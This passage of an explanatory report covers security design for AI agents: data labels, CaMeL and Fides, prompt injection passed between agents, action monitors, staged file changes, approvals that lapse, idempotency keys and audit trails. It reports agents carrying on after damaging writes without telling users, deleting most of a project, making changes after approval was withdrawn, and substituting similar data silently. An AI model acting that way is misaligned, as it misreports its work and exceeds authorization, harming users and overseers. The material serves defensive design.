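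$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the set of sources that $z$ descends from. The rule doesn't assume that the agent copied something from every input. It only ensures that no sensitive source silently disappears from the record.

Suppose the report agent uses 12 approved records that the project team may read, a public template, and a market note from the web that contains the line about Bob:

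| Item | Ancestry | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 records | Itself | Project team | Yes |
| Template | Itself | Anyone | Yes |
| Market note | Itself | Anyone | No |
| Draft report | 12 records, template, market note | Project team | No |
| `summary-7`, made from the draft | 12 records, template, market note | Project team | No |

The task was to send the summary to Alice, but she is not on the project team, so the exit check blocks it even if it contains no confidential figures.

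The invoice case has the same difficulty. The totals that the auditor is allowed to receive come from the same raw rows as the forbidden file, so a rule based only on where data came from would block both. The software also has to track what the agent did with the rows. A trusted program that adds them up outputs only totals, but a language model that summarizes them might include individual invoices.

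### When caution blocks nearly everything

The problem grows as an agent works, because its next output could depend on anything in its conversation so far. Software that can't tell which parts the model used has to give the output the labels of all of them, so labels accumulate, which researchers call label creep. If the report agent opens a personnel file to check the spelling of a name, every later message carries the personnel label, and the exit check will stop even messages that have nothing to do with the file.

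In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among several agents. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls divided among five agents. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and an agent that received one kept it. They then measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

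The arrangement of the agents mattered because intermediaries picked up the labels of whatever they passed on. Gregory and colleagues compared each arrangement with an ideal in which agents that had to share data could do so directly. With four sensitive calls per task, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal. A hierarchy added four points and a ring three. In the running example, an office assistant that relays every result between the other agents would soon carry the labels of all the records they use.

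Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread of labels, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, and even the ideal arrangement could not stop the spread. The simulation involved no language models and had no way to release data, so its results can be used to rank designs but not to estimate how much real office work they would block.

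Another remedy is to track more precisely which messages influenced a model's answer. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds those messages, generates the answer again from them alone, and gives the new answer a less restrictive label.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) adds a check on outgoing information. The company registers each sensitive record with its text, the person it concerns and the people who may receive it. Software outside the agent tracks which records the agent has encountered. Before anything leaves, a separate language model compares the proposed output with all the relevant records. This can catch a paraphrase that a filter that checks only the message would miss, and it could let the lunch invitation through. Code guarantees that the comparison happens, but the result depends on a model's judgment, so the system blocks less but provides less certainty.

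### Who may release labeled data

Alice can receive `summary-7` only if someone declassifies it by relaxing its label to add her as a reader. Zhou and Zhang distinguish declassification from endorsement, which allows less trusted data to influence a protected decision. For example, letting the agent use an address for Alice that it found in a retrieved document would be endorsement. A person authorized to do one isn't automatically authorized to do the other.

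Even if the analyst can open every record in the database, the company must still decide whether the analyst, a manager or the records' owner may approve sending their contents to a partner. An approval tied to the summary's hash and Alice's address can then authorize the release. It should apply only to that version of the summary and leave the labels on the draft and the records unchanged.

Some releases can be automatic. Fides lets a company base a rule on how much information an answer can carry. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted text and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the policy may allow it to influence a consequential call. The company should also limit how often the agent can ask, since 20 such answers can pick out one record among a million. A designated approver still decides whether the draft may leave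 the company, however short the answer.

*SafeFlow* (2026) extends labels to the messages and tool calls of several cooperating agents. A language model points out passages that suggest a risk, but its explanation cannot authorize a release by itself. The system rejects any label outside a set fixed in advance, so a model cannot add a new category, such as "safe to share", in the middle of a task.

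### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) and Fides are well-known designs that apply these ideas to a working agent. They differ mainly in when the agent plans its steps.

In CaMeL, a "privileged" model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any data. For the summary, a simplified program might be:

```python
records = read_records(approved_records)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize for a partner", records)
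send_summary(summary, "alice@partner.example")
```

A second, "quarantined" model processes the untrusted text but cannot call tools. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the security policy before every tool call. If a record contains the line about Bob, that line may end up in the summary, but it can't add a second `send_summary` call to the program.

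Fides keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after receiving the previous result. If a result has a stricter label than the conversation so far, Fides stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. The main model can also open the variable itself, but the conversation then takes on the stricter label, under which the policy may forbid later calls.

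| | CaMeL | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent plans | Before it reads any data | Step by step |
| What the planning model sees | The request and descriptions of the tools | Also any result that doesn't raise the conversation's label, and any variable it opens |
| If data reveals the need for a new step | The agent can take it only if the program already allows for it | The agent can open the data and continue, with tighter limits |
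| Known gap | The interpreter can miss values that depend indirectly on untrusted data | An observer may learn something from which calls the agent makes |

The third row matters for a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app". The privileged model in CaMeL would have to write the program without access to the tasks. An agent using Fides can open the list, but if someone else could have added to it, the list is untrusted and the agent may then be unable to send anything.

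The gap in the last row for Fides is deliberate. If an agent writes to the legal team only when a record mentions a lawsuit, anyone who notices the message learns something about the record. Costa and colleagues point out that closing this gap completely would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible call after the agent reads something confidential.

The original test results are now mainly of historical interest because they came from older models. In 2025, with suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, the benchmark for misled agents. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under enforced policies when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed tasks about as well as unprotected agents.

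### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection does not generally hold in a system where several agents each use it. The report agent may correctly treat a retrieved document as data and then quote it in a message to the reviewing agent. The reviewing agent treats the entire message as its user's instructions, including the quoted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and prove that, under mild assumptions about what agents can do, it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data.

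Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two separate parts:

```python
reviewing_agent(
    message="Check this draft for errors.",
    variables={"draft": draft}
)
```

The reviewing agent's planning model receives only the instruction in `message`. The draft goes in `variables`, which the program can use but the planning model can't read. The interpreter blocks the call if the instruction depends on any tool's output, and it keeps each variable's labels attached when passing the variable to the next agent.

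Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and ran 949 attack tests on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for most of the successful attacks without protection. Unprotected Claude Fable 5 had a 1.5% attack success rate, and no attacks succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5. The benchmark can therefore show little benefit for stronger models, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that more adaptive attacks might still succeed.

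The protection made the agents less useful. On 112 tasks from a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most failures occurred because an agent had committed to a plan before reading the data. In some, the agent could not find data for the requested period or machine, so it returned data for a similar one, and the program that had called it continued running. In this way, a report for Alice could contain last quarter's revenue even without an attack.

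All these tests ran without policies on where data may go. They show that untrusted text could not add calls to the agents' plans, but they don't measure whether confidential data leaked. Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which every agent works for a single parent, so agents that share a memory or write to each other as equals would need further protection. If another company runs the reviewing agent, the first company also has to trust it to keep the two parts of the message separate.

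### A monitor that follows the ancestry

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, whose approval screen helped people refuse unsafe requests in the earlier user study, uses a monitor to apply the lineage rule. The monitor records an agent's calls, with their arguments and effects, and does not use the agent's account of its work. Before a consequential call, it works out the combined effect of the call and the steps that led to it, and compares this with the user's restrictions. It then returns a verdict of "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are too incomplete to decide, "unknown".

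In a test with 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, or 89.2%. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On 120 legitimate actions, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Cumulative violations were harder to detect than local ones, and the monitor caught fewer of them when the researchers removed any one of its parts:

| Monitor | Cumulative violations detected, out of 80 |
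|---|---|
| Complete | 69 |
| Without lineage | 48 |
| Without the user's restrictions | 30 |
| Without the accumulated history | 16 |

The last row is the most direct evidence here that checking each call separately misses violations that build up over several calls. The row above it shows that a general warning about sensitive actions can't replace the user's own words, such as "summary totals only".

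A second test used the monitor as a gate that blocked every call with a "violation" or "unknown" verdict. Without the gate, an agent based on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B carried out an unsafe action in 52 of 120 runs designed to mislead it (43.3%). With the gate, it did so in six (5.0%). For an agent based on another small model, Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. With the gate, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The monitor typically took 24 milliseconds per check and made no calls to a language model.

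These results come from 24 pairs of scripted scenarios that the researchers ran many times with small variations, so the 120 violations are not independent cases. The monitor also had a complete record of the agents' actions. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. Blocking every "unknown" then reduced the completion rate for legitimate runs to 76.7%. Records will often be incomplete in work that crosses several companies, because one company has no record of the calls that another company's agent makes.

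### Summaries that mix facts with approvals

Suppose the reviewing agent returns the note "Revenue figure confirmed, release to partner approved." The confirmation may come from record 12. The approval may come from the analyst, who approved release only to Alice, or from a colleague's margin comment on the draft. The note doesn't identify the source of either part, and it omits the analyst's restriction to Alice.

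Zhou and Zhang propose linking every claim in a summary to the original statement and recording which decisions its source may influence. Before an agent acts on a claim, software can check whether the original supports it and whether the source had the authority to make that decision. For example, the software could accept a directory as a source for Alice's address, but not as approval to send her anything. They list this as an open problem because the links are hard to preserve when an agent merges or rewords claims from several sources. Until it is solved, the mail server should look up the approval in a separate record and ignore any mention of it in a summary.

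### Memory and cached copies

Agents that save notes between tasks can carry information well beyond a single session. The report agent might save a figure from record 12 as background and, a month later, include it in a message to another partner. If the agent saved only the text, nothing connects the figure to the restricted record. Each note therefore needs the same lineage and labels as a document.

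Saved notes can also preserve untrusted text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, lists changes to memory among the actions that untrusted data should not influence without authorization. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against carrying output based on untrusted data into an agent's next job, where the planning model might treat it as trusted. GAAP, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks so that later checks can take earlier disclosures into account.

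Copies also remain after access to the source ends. If the company withdraws the agent's access to record 12, the records server will block further reads, but the figures may still be in the draft, the agent's notes and a cached tool result. Zhou and Zhang point out that information a workflow has already stored requires separate controls on its later use and release. Lineage lets the company search for everything derived from record 12. The exit check should also use the current list of readers, since a list saved with the copy may be out of date.

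### Labels the next system cannot read

A label protects data only if the next system can read and apply it. Fides keeps labels in a metadata field beside each tool result. If the document system ignores that field when the agent files the report, it stores the text without the label. The next agent to open the report then has only the folder's access rights to rely on. A restriction is lost in the same way when permission to email only Alice becomes a general token for sending mail.

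MCP has no standard trust and sensitivity labels yet, and the proposal for them was still a draft in April. MCP's interest group is also considering whether annotations should apply to a tool's results as well as its definition. Annotating results would matter for a tool like `read_record`, which may return a public address in one call and a confidential price in the next.

For now, a company can treat any system that doesn't preserve labels as an exit. Before the agent files the report, the policy engine would compare the report's permitted readers with everyone who can open the folder. This rule is strict, but it doesn't require the document system to interpret the report or its labels.

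### The Asana leak

Labels on the agent's side give little protection if a server returns another customer's data. Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on May 1, 2025. On June 4 it discovered a bug that could have let users of the server see other organizations' data, described in the customer notice quoted by UpGuard (2025) as "certain information from your Asana domain". Asana said the cause was not a hack, and UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data.

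Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Each user's permissions still limited what the bug let them see.

Asana took the server offline on the day it found the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status messages, shows that on June 5 Asana described the outage as maintenance, and that it first mentioned a bug on June 16. It notified customers that day. Lyons reported in The Register that the server was back after nearly two weeks. Customers had to reconnect manually, which gave them a chance to decide whether they still wanted the connection.

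Fixing the server did not remove data that had already reached other companies' AI applications. Asana offered customers logs to help them check whether data had crossed between accounts. It also asked them to review what they had recently accessed through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization".

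## Writing results back safely

Asana could take its server offline within a day, but it had to ask its customers to delete the data that had already reached them. A company whose agents write into other systems has the same problem. It can reverse some write-backs on its own, while others depend on whoever received the result:

| Write-back | How the company can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
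| Saving a draft of the summary | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody has opened it |
| Editing a shared document that keeps old versions | Restore the earlier version | Decisions that colleagues based on the wrong text |
| Deleting a customer record | Restore it from a backup, if there is one | The loss of any change since the last backup |
| Sending the summary to Alice | Ask Alice to delete it | What Alice has read, and any copies |

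Zhong and colleagues collected reports of file damage. Among those that made the outcome clear, 40% described permanent loss of some or all of the data, 29% a laborious recovery and 31% an easy one. People are more likely to report serious damage, so the share of all mistakes that cause permanent loss is probably lower. A company also can't count on the agent to report a bad write. In 68% of the reports that mentioned the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

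### Reviewing a change before it takes effect

With staging, the agent puts its proposed change in a holding area, a reviewer compares it with the current state, and the change takes effect only if the reviewer accepts it.

Software developers do this with pull requests. A developer or an agent edits a copy of the code and asks to merge it into the main version. The reviewer sees the removed lines beside the added ones, and the main version doesn't change until someone with permission to merge accepts the edits. For the report, the agent could save its new version in a folder that only the analyst can open, and the document system could show how it differs from last month's.

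Some office software has a similar stage before a change takes effect, such as the drafts folder in a mail program, suggested edits in a word processor, or a payment that a company creates and later confirms. Other systems apply an update as soon as the request arrives. The UT Austin lecture slides give the example of a program that posts grades to Canvas, a course management platform. No permission prompt appears because the program does not make a tool call, and the operating system cannot detect wrong grades, so the developers have to build any approval step themselves.

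A company can build the missing stage itself. For example, an agent that needs to correct a customer's address writes the old and new values to a table of pending changes. It has no credential for the customer database. A separate program shows a reviewer the difference. If the reviewer approves, the program checks that the database still holds the old value before writing the new one. Without that check, the agent's change could overwrite a correction someone else made while it was pending.

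### A filesystem that holds an agent's changes

Zhong and colleagues built this stage into YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between a coding agent and the user's real files. It works as follows:

1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new contents separately and records the change in a log. Deleting a file only hides it from the agent.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
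3. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a path that the user has not yet allowed or blocked. If nobody answers in time, it denies access.
4. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits or discards them. The agent cannot do either.

Git, the version control system behind most pull requests, offers less protection because it tracks only selected files and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

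Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. A code formatter, for example, also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, including those made by a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original folder. YoloFS still held those changes back, so the user could have rejected them.

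The tests had no human reviewers, so they don't show how often people would have caught the last three. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%), and it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9.

Staging can prevent the kind of loss described in one report in the collection. A user of Cursor, an AI coding program, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. With staging, the files would have stayed in place, and the user would have seen a list of deletions much longer than the list of duplicates. A fixed limit, such as requiring separate approval to delete more than 20 files, would also help users who commit changes without reading them.

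### Letting the agent go ahead provisionally

YoloFS lets an agent act before the user reviews its work. Zhong and colleagues argue that users then make fewer and better-informed decisions, because they review what a command did instead of guessing its effects from its text. The agent can also keep working while the analyst is in a meeting. APPA, a system in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, similarly uses isolated branches so that an agent can continue after a policy blocks its current path.

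Provisional changes work well if they stay hidden until someone accepts them. Making changes live and rolling them back after a refusal is riskier, because other people may act on them in the meantime. If the report agent files a provisional report where the sales team can read it, a salesperson may quote a wrong figure to a customer before the analyst objects, and restoring the old report will not correct what the customer heard.

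Later steps can also depend on the provisional one. Suppose the reviewing agent comments on the provisional report and the report agent writes the summary from it. If the analyst then rejects the report, the company has to discard the comments and the summary too. It can find them if it has recorded their lineage, but it may be unable to discard work that has gone to another company's agent.

A single review at the end can also be hard for the reviewer, because it replaces many small prompts with one long list. An analyst who has waited an hour for the result may be reluctant to reject it. Provisional work therefore seems best kept in a private area that the company controls, with a mandatory stop before anything leaves it.

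### Approvals that lapse before the write

An agent often reads an approval, prepares its change and writes it some time later. If someone withdraws the approval in between, the agent may still make the change, and the receiving system may report success. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system that makes the change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step as the write. For filing the report, it would check that:

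- an approval for this exact change is still in force;
- the facts behind the approval still hold, for example that the stored document is still version 7;
- any earlier step that the approval depends on, such as the review, is complete;
- the request matches the change that the approval describes;
- nobody has canceled the task.

One justification has to meet all these conditions. Suppose the analyst approves replacing version 7 of the report, and a colleague's edit then turns it into version 8. A manager approves replacing version 8 but later withdraws that approval. A careless check could find an approval in force (the analyst's) and an approval for the current version (the manager's), and let the write through although nobody's current approval covers it. If $J$ is a justification and $s$ a condition, the check must establish the first of these statements, while the careless check establishes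 only the second:

$$\exists J\,\forall s:\; J \text{ meets } s \qquad\qquad \forall s\,\exists J:\; J \text{ meets } s$$

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security advisories about related flaws, all since fixed, in three deployed agent programs, Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the program did. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the sample does not show how common the problem is across products.

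Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 office and software tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an unauthorized change when the receiving system did not check:

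| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests.)

A notice helped every model, but most models made little use of the status tool. In many runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so those figures mainly show what happens when the receiving system doesn't check. With the check in place, no unauthorized change went through, but the design guaranteed this because the system enforced the same rule that the test used to determine whether a change was authorized.

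A refusal at the last moment need not waste an agent's work. In a set of coding tasks, agents were not told that they had lost permission to publish a bug fix to the production version. After the refusal, the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol published the fix to a separately approved test version in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions provided, and stopped in the other.

A system that holds both the approval and the document can easily check the approval and write the change in one step. If a separate service holds the approvals, Santos-Grueiro has that service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact change. The document system uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Withdrawing approval after the reservation is issued has no effect until the reservation expires, so the system should request the reservation just before writing. In tests on two cloud machines,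 the whole exchange typically took under 60 milliseconds, and a one-second reservation was long enough for every write that did not compete with another for the same document.

### When a call times out

Suppose the report agent calls `send_summary` and receives no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the mail server may have failed before sending the message. The message may also have gone out and only the reply been lost. The agent gets the same timeout in each case. If it tries again, Alice may receive the summary twice, and if it gives up, she may receive nothing.

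Some operations are idempotent, which means that repeating them has no further effect. Setting a report's status to "filed" is one, but sending a message or making a payment is not. For these, the sender can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time it retries the operation. Under IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the body that standardizes internet protocols, the exchange works like this:

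1. The client chooses a key for the operation and sends it with the request.
2. The server looks up the key and, if it uses one, a fingerprint of the request. If both are new, it carries out the operation and saves the result.
3. If the reply is lost, the client sends the same request with the same key.
4. The server finds the key and returns the saved result without repeating the operation.

If keys expire, the server has to publish how long it keeps them. If the mail server deletes a key after a day and the agent retries after a weekend, Alice will get a second copy.

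The NSA says that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to implementers, who may overlook it. An MCP request ID can't serve as the idempotency key, because a client that resends a call after a pause has to use a new ID. As of March 2026, MCP's maintainers had put off adding a dedicated key field until a future proposal. The `idempotentHint` label marks a tool as safe to repeat, but like MCP's other hints, it is unverified. Munjal's slides for an MCP developer conference show a refund tool that carries this label falsely, so an agent that trusts it could refund a customer twice.

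Ordinary software repeats a failed request exactly, but a language model may write a new one. If it rewords the subject line, a server that detects duplicates by their contents would treat the message as new. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may also split the request or switch to another tool after a timeout. If the report agent uploads the summary to a shared folder and sends Alice the link, neither system can detect the repetition from its own records.

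The model should therefore not choose the key. The host or a gateway can attach one tied to the approved operation, such as the approval ID, `ap-104`. If the agent rewords its request, the server should reject it because the key is the same but the contents differ. The host should also block other ways of delivering the summary until it knows what happened to the first attempt.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) turns this into a procedure for unknown outcomes. The approval for a message counts as used as soon as the request goes out, and it stays used while the outcome is unknown. The system asks the mail provider whether the message was sent. If it was, the system records the result. If the provider confirms that it wasn't, the system must also make sure that the first request can't still arrive late, for example by having the provider cancel it, before it releases the approval or allows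 one replacement.

In 210 trials with the payment company Stripe, every outcome matched what Tong and colleagues had specified in advance. Another 80 runs, on Stripe and the email service Resend, produced no duplicates, even though they included crashes and payments that the test confirmed and canceled at the same time. Both providers offer the functions that the procedure needs. If a provider can neither recognize duplicates nor report the outcome, the system does not retry automatically, and a person has to find out what happened.

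The strictest version of the system, which allowed only the exact operations on an approved list, also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 35 to 44 percentage points.

### Two agents with one purchase between them

An idempotency key prevents one operation from running twice, but it doesn't prevent two agents from exceeding a limit with two different operations. For example, Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that are each allowed to buy one item and together buy two for a user who wanted one.

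A shared counter is not enough if the agents check it first and update it later. Agent A reads that one purchase remains, and agent B reads the same before A has finished. Both then buy. The check and the update have to happen as one indivisible step, which a database can do with a single command:

```sql
UPDATE task_limits
SET remaining = remaining - 1
WHERE task = 'order-58' AND remaining >= 1;
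```

If the command changes one row, the agent has reserved the purchase and may go ahead. If it changes none, the limit is used up and the agent has to stop. The database runs the two agents' commands on that row one after the other, so only one can succeed. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar rule under load. When 16 programs tried to update the same record at once, each with approval for its current version, one succeeded in each test and the other 15 were refused.

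The same method would stop the report agent and an office assistant from each sending Alice a summary when the analyst had approved only one. It works only if every agent has to make a reservation before it acts, because an agent with its own mail credential could otherwise send the summary without one.

A timeout makes it harder to count purchases. If agent A reserves the only purchase allowed and then loses contact with the shop, it may or may not have bought the item. Releasing the reservation could lead to a second purchase, while holding it indefinitely could leave the user without the item. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, with its outcome marked as unknown, until the shop confirms what happened. Other agents can then allow for the possibility that the item has already been bought.

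### Repairing one write with another

When a change can't be undone, a company can sometimes offset it with a second change, called a compensating action. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s. Developers pair each step of a long process with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

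A repair is also a write-back, so it can do harm too. Suppose the agent puts a wrong figure into the report as version 8 and a colleague adds a paragraph in version 9. Restoring version 7 would remove both the figure and the paragraph. Repairs can also time out, so they need idempotency keys too. An agent authorized to make a payment isn't necessarily authorized to refund it. A company should decide in advance which repairs an agent may make and which need a person.

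No repair takes back a disclosure, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so the strictest check belongs before a message goes out.

### What withdrawing an approval can still stop

An analyst who has second thoughts about the summary can withdraw the approval at any time, but the effect depends on how far the message has got:

| When the analyst withdraws | What the withdrawal achieves | What else the company needs |
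|---|---|---|
| Before the agent calls `send_summary` | The mail server refuses the call | A mail server that looks up the approval's current status |
| While the message is in the company's queue | The message stays in the queue | A second check when the queue releases the message |
| After the mail server has handed it to an outside provider | No retry or new message goes out, but this one still may | A provider that can cancel a request and report its outcome |
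| After delivery | No further message goes out | Alice's cooperation |

In the system by Tong and colleagues, the software checks the approval and records the request as submitted in one step. A withdrawal of approval stops the request only if it arrives before this step. If it arrives later, the system still has to find out what happened to the request and record the result under the original approval.

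Zhou and Zhang describe a case in which approval is withdrawn after a request times out. The withdrawal blocks a retry, but the company still doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded. If it can only find out by resending the request with its key, the withdrawal prevents that too. The company therefore needs a separate status query that doesn't resend the request, and this query should stay permitted after the approval has ended.

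Outside services differ in whether they can cancel a submitted request, recognize duplicates or report an outcome, and some can do only one of these. Someone should check which of them a service can do before an agent gets write access to it. If it can do none, the analyst can stop a message only before the agent's call leaves the company.

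## Audit trails and the legal duties behind them

Once a message has left the company, the company can only find out what happened. Suppose that a month later Alice's firm mentions a confidential price that it should not have received. An investigator would ask what the agent did, on whose authority, and what the analyst saw before approving the message. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, a September 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, Duraphe writes that until an incident makes them check, most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorized it.

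### What an investigator needs

For Alice's summary, these fields would answer the investigator's questions:

| Question | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Operation and exact arguments | `send_summary`, with `summary-7` and Alice's address |
| | Hash of the text | `a7f2` |
| | Outcome | Sent, with the mail provider's message ID |
| On whose authority? | User and acting agent | The analyst; `report-agent` |
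| | Task and policy version | `partner-report`; version 8, mail rule |
| | Approval | `ap-104`, with its approver and expiry time |
| What did the approver see? | The prompt as displayed | The summary's text, Alice's address, the sources and any warnings |
| | When the prompt appeared and when the answer came | 16:08 and 16:11 |
| What else belongs to this job? | Trace ID | One identifier that every system involved writes in its log |

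The NSA advises companies to log every tool and model call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. Surapani and colleagues would add the user's original request, the chain of delegation at the time of the call, the policy rule that applied and the status of any approval.

Neither list includes the prompt. Without it, the record shows that the analyst clicked "yes" but not whether Alice's address or the confidential price was on the screen. The approval service can store the prompt as it appeared, or store the data and the template version used to produce it. The times of the prompt and the answer are also useful, because a gap of two seconds would suggest that the analyst didn't read the summary, although a gap of three minutes wouldn't prove that they did.

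The log should also include refused calls and unanswered prompts. If it contained only successful calls, the investigator would not learn that the agent had tried to write to Bob an hour earlier.

### A trail across two companies

Suppose an outside firm runs the reviewing agent. The combined trail for the report could then look like this, with short strings such as `5be1` standing for hashes:

| Time | Log | Entry |
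|---|---|---|
| 15:02 | Company, host | The analyst starts `partner-report` with the instruction that only an approved summary may go to Alice |
| 15:04 | Company, records server | `report-agent`, acting for the analyst, reads the 12 approved records |
| 15:20 | Company, gateway | `report-agent` sends draft `5be1` to the review firm |
| 15:20 | Review firm, reviewing agent | Draft `5be1` arrives and Task `review-31` opens |
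| 15:24 | Review firm, reviewing agent | The agent passes draft `5be1` to a third firm's agent to check the figures, under Task `check-7` |
| 15:31 | Review firm, reviewing agent | Both Tasks end, and review `c09d` goes back to the company |
| 16:08 | Company, approval service | The prompt shows summary `a7f2`, Alice's address and the sources |
| 16:11 | Company, approval service | The analyst approves, which creates `ap-104` |
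| 16:12 | Company, mail server | Summary `a7f2` goes to Alice and uses up `ap-104` |

With all nine entries, the investigator can confirm that the analyst approved the same text that Alice received. The entry for 15:24 also shows that a third firm had the whole draft, so the price may have leaked from that firm rather than through the summary.

An investigator could learn much less from the separate logs. The mail server's log contains a message to Alice with a valid approval, but not the records used for the summary. The records server's log contains 12 permitted reads. The company's own logs show a draft sent at 15:20 and a review received at 15:31, but nothing about the third firm. With only these logs, the investigator would probably blame the summary.

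A2A's identifiers don't close this gap by themselves. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes brokers, which are agents that pass work to other agents. Each broker generates its own Task and context identifiers for the requests it receives and keeps a table that links them to the identifiers the next agent uses. The client never sees the later identifiers. In the example, the company has `review-31`, the third firm has `check-7`, and only the review firm can connect them.

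That firm may not be able to do so for long. MuleSoft's brokers can store past conversations, but not tool calls or their results. The stored conversations expire after 24 hours by default and can be kept for at most 30 days. MuleSoft offers this storage as a memory for agents, so it does not replace an audit log. A company that uses an outside reviewing agent should agree in advance on which identifiers both sides record, how long they keep their logs and who may ask for extracts.

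Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for this problem, in which a call has a valid credential but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorized. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organizations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure is self-reported, and some of the organizations may not have tried to trace a real action.

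### What the protocols supply

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated its logging feature, which will keep working for at least 12 months. The feature lets a server send log messages to the client during a request, but only if the client asks for them in that request, so it suits debugging better than auditing. MCP's recommended replacement for new software is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records of what programs do. Servers on the user's machine can write to the standard error stream instead.

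The revision also documents how a trace identifier travels with a call. The client puts it in the request's metadata:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-7d3e1c90ab5246f8b1e04c6a92fd8135-5a1f8c3e70b94d26-01"
}
```

The first two digits give the format's version. The long string is the trace ID, which stays the same for the whole job. The next string identifies the operation that made this call, and the last two digits show whether the caller may have recorded the trace. When the records server calls a storage service, it passes on the same trace ID with a new identifier for its own operation. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), monitoring software can then display everything from the host to the last system as a single tree.

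According to SEP-414, the proposal behind the change, several Model Context Protocol (MCP) implementations already worked this way. The maintainers wrote the convention down because even a small difference would break the link, for example if one developer added a prefix to the name `traceparent` and another did not.

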